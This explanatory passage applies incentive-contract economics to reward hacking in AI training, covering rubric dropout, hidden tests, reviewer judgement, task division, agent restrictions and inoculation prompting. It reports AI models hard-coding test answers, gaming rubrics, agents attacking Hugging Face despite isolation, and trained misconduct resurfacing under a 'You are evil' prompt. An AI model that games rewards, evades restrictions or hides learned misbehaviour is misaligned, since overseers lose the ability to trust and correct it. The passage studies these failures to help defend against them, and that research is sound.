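Penalties for known faults would work like the measure (0, 1) in the example above. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that such penalties can help, and that revising the rubric during training can too. But somebody has to write the penalties, and they can cover only faults that somebody has noticed.

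### Hidden and random criteria

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a syllabus if they could not know which part the exam would cover. Ederer and colleagues examine when such secrecy works. In their model, the principal wants balanced effort on two activities. The agent finds one of them easier, but the principal does not know which. Effort costs the agent

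½(effort on the easier activity + λ × effort on the harder one)²

where λ is greater than 1. If the principal announces equal rates of pay, the agent does only the easier activity. Paying λ times as much for the harder one would make the agent willing to do both, but the principal does not know which one that is. Offering a choice of contracts does not help, because the agent would pick the one that pays more for the activity they find easy.

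The principal can instead wait until the work is finished, then toss a coin to decide which activity to reward more. The table applies Ederer and colleagues' formulas to an example in which the chosen activity earns b = 1 per unit, the other earns nothing, and λ = 1.2.

| Agent's risk aversion, r | Effort on the easier activity | Effort on the harder activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
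| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

An agent who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average rate, which is ½ for both activities, and so does only the easier one. The coin toss helps only because a risk-averse agent does some of both, in case the coin favours the activity they would otherwise neglect.

The coin toss exposes the agent to extra risk, and the principal has to compensate the agent for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced contract is better if the principal knows which activity the agent finds easier, if the agent is not risk averse enough, or if balance is not important enough to the principal. The coin toss is better if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one activity, or is very risk averse and the measures contain little noise.

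An AI system in standard training has no such aversion to risk. Training tends to follow the average score, so tossing a coin between two criteria should have the same average effect as rewarding both at half the rate. Choosing criteria at random nevertheless helped in *Rubric Dropout*, which removed a random part of the rubric at each training step and scored all the answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. Removing about half of the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

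The paper suggests that removing criteria at random works by adding noise where a model depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers each beat their rivals by 4 points. One gains all 4 points from a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so the training signal to imitate the first is less consistent. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition and does not establish it as the cause.

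Removing criteria one at a time works less well when several repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, the chance of removing all three is only 12.5% when each is removed independently, compared with 50% when they are removed as a group. Removing similar criteria together raised scores in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered scores, with the medical score falling to 27.0%.

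These gains are small compared with the decline from over-optimisation. Random criteria had little effect on the best score during training and mainly slowed the later fall, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, and the paper reports only one run for each setting.

Hidden tests work for a different reason. They lower the average reward for hard-coding answers, so they work even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Suppose a program must handle 100 inputs, and the developer tests it on 10 chosen at random after the agent has finished. If the agent hard-coded the answers to 50 inputs instead of solving the problem, the program has less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 10 tests, while a program that solves the problem always passes.

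If the developer uses the same hidden tests throughout training, the model may still learn whatever passes them. A signal that the developer keeps out of the reward, such as a separate set of tests or the model's written reasoning, can stay informative because training does not directly favour behaviour that makes the signal look better.

### Judgement after the fact

A supervisor who looks at finished work can adjust for gaming that nobody foresaw when setting the reward. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) models bonuses of this kind.

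A court cannot enforce such a bonus because it cannot check the judgement. The firm can therefore save money by claiming that good work was bad. In the model, workers who have been cheated never trust such a promise again. If the firm could not operate without that trust, it pays the bonus only if

profit per period ≥ discount rate × bonus

The discount rate measures how much the firm prefers money now to money one period later. In one of their examples, the ideal bonus equals the full value of the worker's contribution. A firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise that bonus. At 7%, the firm can credibly promise at most 89% of that bonus, and at 10% workers would not believe any promise of a bonus.

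A good objective measure can destroy this trust, because the firm can break its promise and still pay workers by the measure. In another example, with a discount rate of 8%, no promised bonus is credible if paying by the measure alone achieves more than 52% of the first-best surplus (before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere). Between 24% and 52%, improving the measure reduces the bonus the firm can promise. Below 24%, the firm could not profit from using the measure alone, so improving it raises the value of keeping the workers' trust and lets the firm promise a larger bonus.

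Baker and colleagues also consider a firm that decides, after the work is done, how much weight to give an objective measure. Developers can do the same by reading how an AI agent passed a test and cancelling the reward if it cheated. In ordinary training, this does not depend on the agent's trust, because the agent does not choose its behaviour in response to a promise. Trust would matter if an agent anticipated how its developers would treat it.

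The main drawbacks for a developer are therefore the time reviewers spend and the mistakes they make. If reviewers don't notice a trick, their approval rewards it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people with a few minutes per task often approved wrong answers, so judging work afterwards helps only if reviewers can tell how good the work is.

### Dividing the work

An employer can also protect unmeasured work by assigning measured and unmeasured work to different people. Suppose two employees would each willingly work 40 hours a week without a bonus. If both do both kinds of work, a bonus for the measured work may draw them away from the unmeasured work. If each does only one kind, the employer can pay a large bonus to the one doing measured work and a fixed wage to the other. The first may then work 50 hours, while the second still spends 40 hours on the unmeasured work.

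Holmström and Milgrom prove a version of this result for two identical agents and many small tasks. The principal does best by giving the tasks that are hardest to measure to one agent and the easiest to the other, who receives stronger incentives and works harder. They also find that two agents should never share responsibility for a task, because the principal would then have to expose both of them to the task's risk. This concern about risk does not apply to AI systems, but separating measured from unmeasured work could still help.

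For example, a developer could train one model intensively to write code that passes tests and use another, trained without that reward, to write the documentation. But some tasks cannot be separated. A model makes many decisions that affect a program's clarity while getting it to pass the tests, just as a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. For this reason, Holmström and Milgrom call their own account of job design a caricature.

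Dividing work between copies of the same model can produce results that one copy cannot, but only under certain conditions. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a designer who gives each copy a different reward through its prompt and then combines the outputs. The prompts can refer only to broad features of the output, so some results are impossible to get from a single copy. Combining outputs can help in three ways:

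- The combined output can be beyond the ability of any single copy. If each copy invents different references, keeping only those that appear on every list could remove the inventions.
- The combined output can include more kinds of content. One copy may list papers on one topic and another copy papers on a second, when no available prompt would make a single copy cover both.
- The combined output can be more moderate. Each copy may go to the limit of what the model can do in some direction, while the combination stays within those limits.

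Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that if none of these happens, combining outputs gives the designer nothing that one copy could not. Even one of them happening may not be enough, so they also give stricter conditions that guarantee a benefit. They produced examples of all three with GPT models in a simple reference-listing task. Combining outputs does not remove errors that the copies share, such as an invented paper that appears in every copy's list.

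### Restricting what the agent may do

Employers often ban personal phone calls at work because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on the length of calls, even though an occasional call does little harm. Holmström and Milgrom show that such bans are most useful when the employer cannot reward the main job strongly.

In an invented example, an hour of work is worth $10 to the employer, and t hours of a personal activity are worth 16t − 2t² dollars to the employee. The employee continues the activity until another hour of it would be worth no more than the reward for an hour of work.

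| Reward per hour of work | Hours on the personal activity | Value to the employee | Value of the lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 | $24 | $20 |
| $2 | 3.5 | $31.50 | $35 |

The employer should allow the activity at $8, because it is worth more than the work it displaces, but ban it at $2, because the employee spends too long on it. Jobs that are hard to measure should therefore have weaker rewards and more rules, which Holmström and Milgrom offer as an explanation for bureaucracy. It may even be best for the employer to ban a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if employees would spend too much time on the first.

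For an AI agent, the counterpart is a limit on the files, tools and websites it can use. In the earlier coding example, preventing tampering could raise the surplus from a tenth to a half of the first-best level. The rest of the loss came from untested work, which restrictions do not improve.

Removing a project's stored history would block a common way of cheating found in Luo and colleagues' audit, but it would also prevent an honest agent from using the history to understand the code. Restrictions also have to hold against an agent that tries to get around them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they were supposed to be isolated.

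Giving an agent another permitted action can also help, as the option of asking for human help did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

### Changing what the agent cares about

All of these remedies take the agent's preferences as given. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, incentive pay is unnecessary if the agent already wants what the principal wants. This is the case B = −C, in which anything that increases the principal's benefit reduces the agent's cost by the same amount. An agent on a fixed wage then chooses the first best, so the principal does not need to measure anything. For example, a school that could identify teachers who share its priorities exactly could pay them a fixed salary without measuring their performance.

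Employers mostly have to find people with suitable preferences, while developers can try to train a model to have them. But training on a flawed reward can spread misconduct to other tasks, as it did in MacDiarmid and co-authors' experiments. One way to limit this is inoculation prompting, in which developers give the model instructions during training that request or permit the bad behaviour the reward encourages, then remove those instructions afterwards.

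*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) gives a rough mathematical account of why this might work. If the instruction already makes the model take a shortcut, training has little left to change. Suppose a reward pushes a model to take a shortcut every time, and 60% of any change training makes to its behaviour carries over to ordinary use.

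| Instructions in training | Shortcut rate before training, with these instructions | Change in training | Rate in ordinary use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | +90 points | 64% |
| Permit the shortcut | 95% | +5 points | 13% |

The numbers are invented, but the account predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it will remain afterwards. The paper's experiments matched this prediction.

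The model may still learn the behaviour but not show it under ordinary instructions. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious and evil. With no instructions, or with instructions to be helpful and honest, the models did not show the wider misconduct that such training can cause. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even telling the models that they wrote secure code brought some of it back. A developer who uses this method therefore has to test the model under many instructions, not only the usual ones.

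Developers can also correct a known fault by training the model further, and AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

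The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced human researchers did not improve the results.

The separate benchmark and the audits make it less likely that the agents merely gamed their targets. But the method depends on public benchmarks that already measure each failure, and a model may have faults that no benchmark covers. Someone would have to find such a fault and work out how to measure it before an automated researcher could use the method on it.
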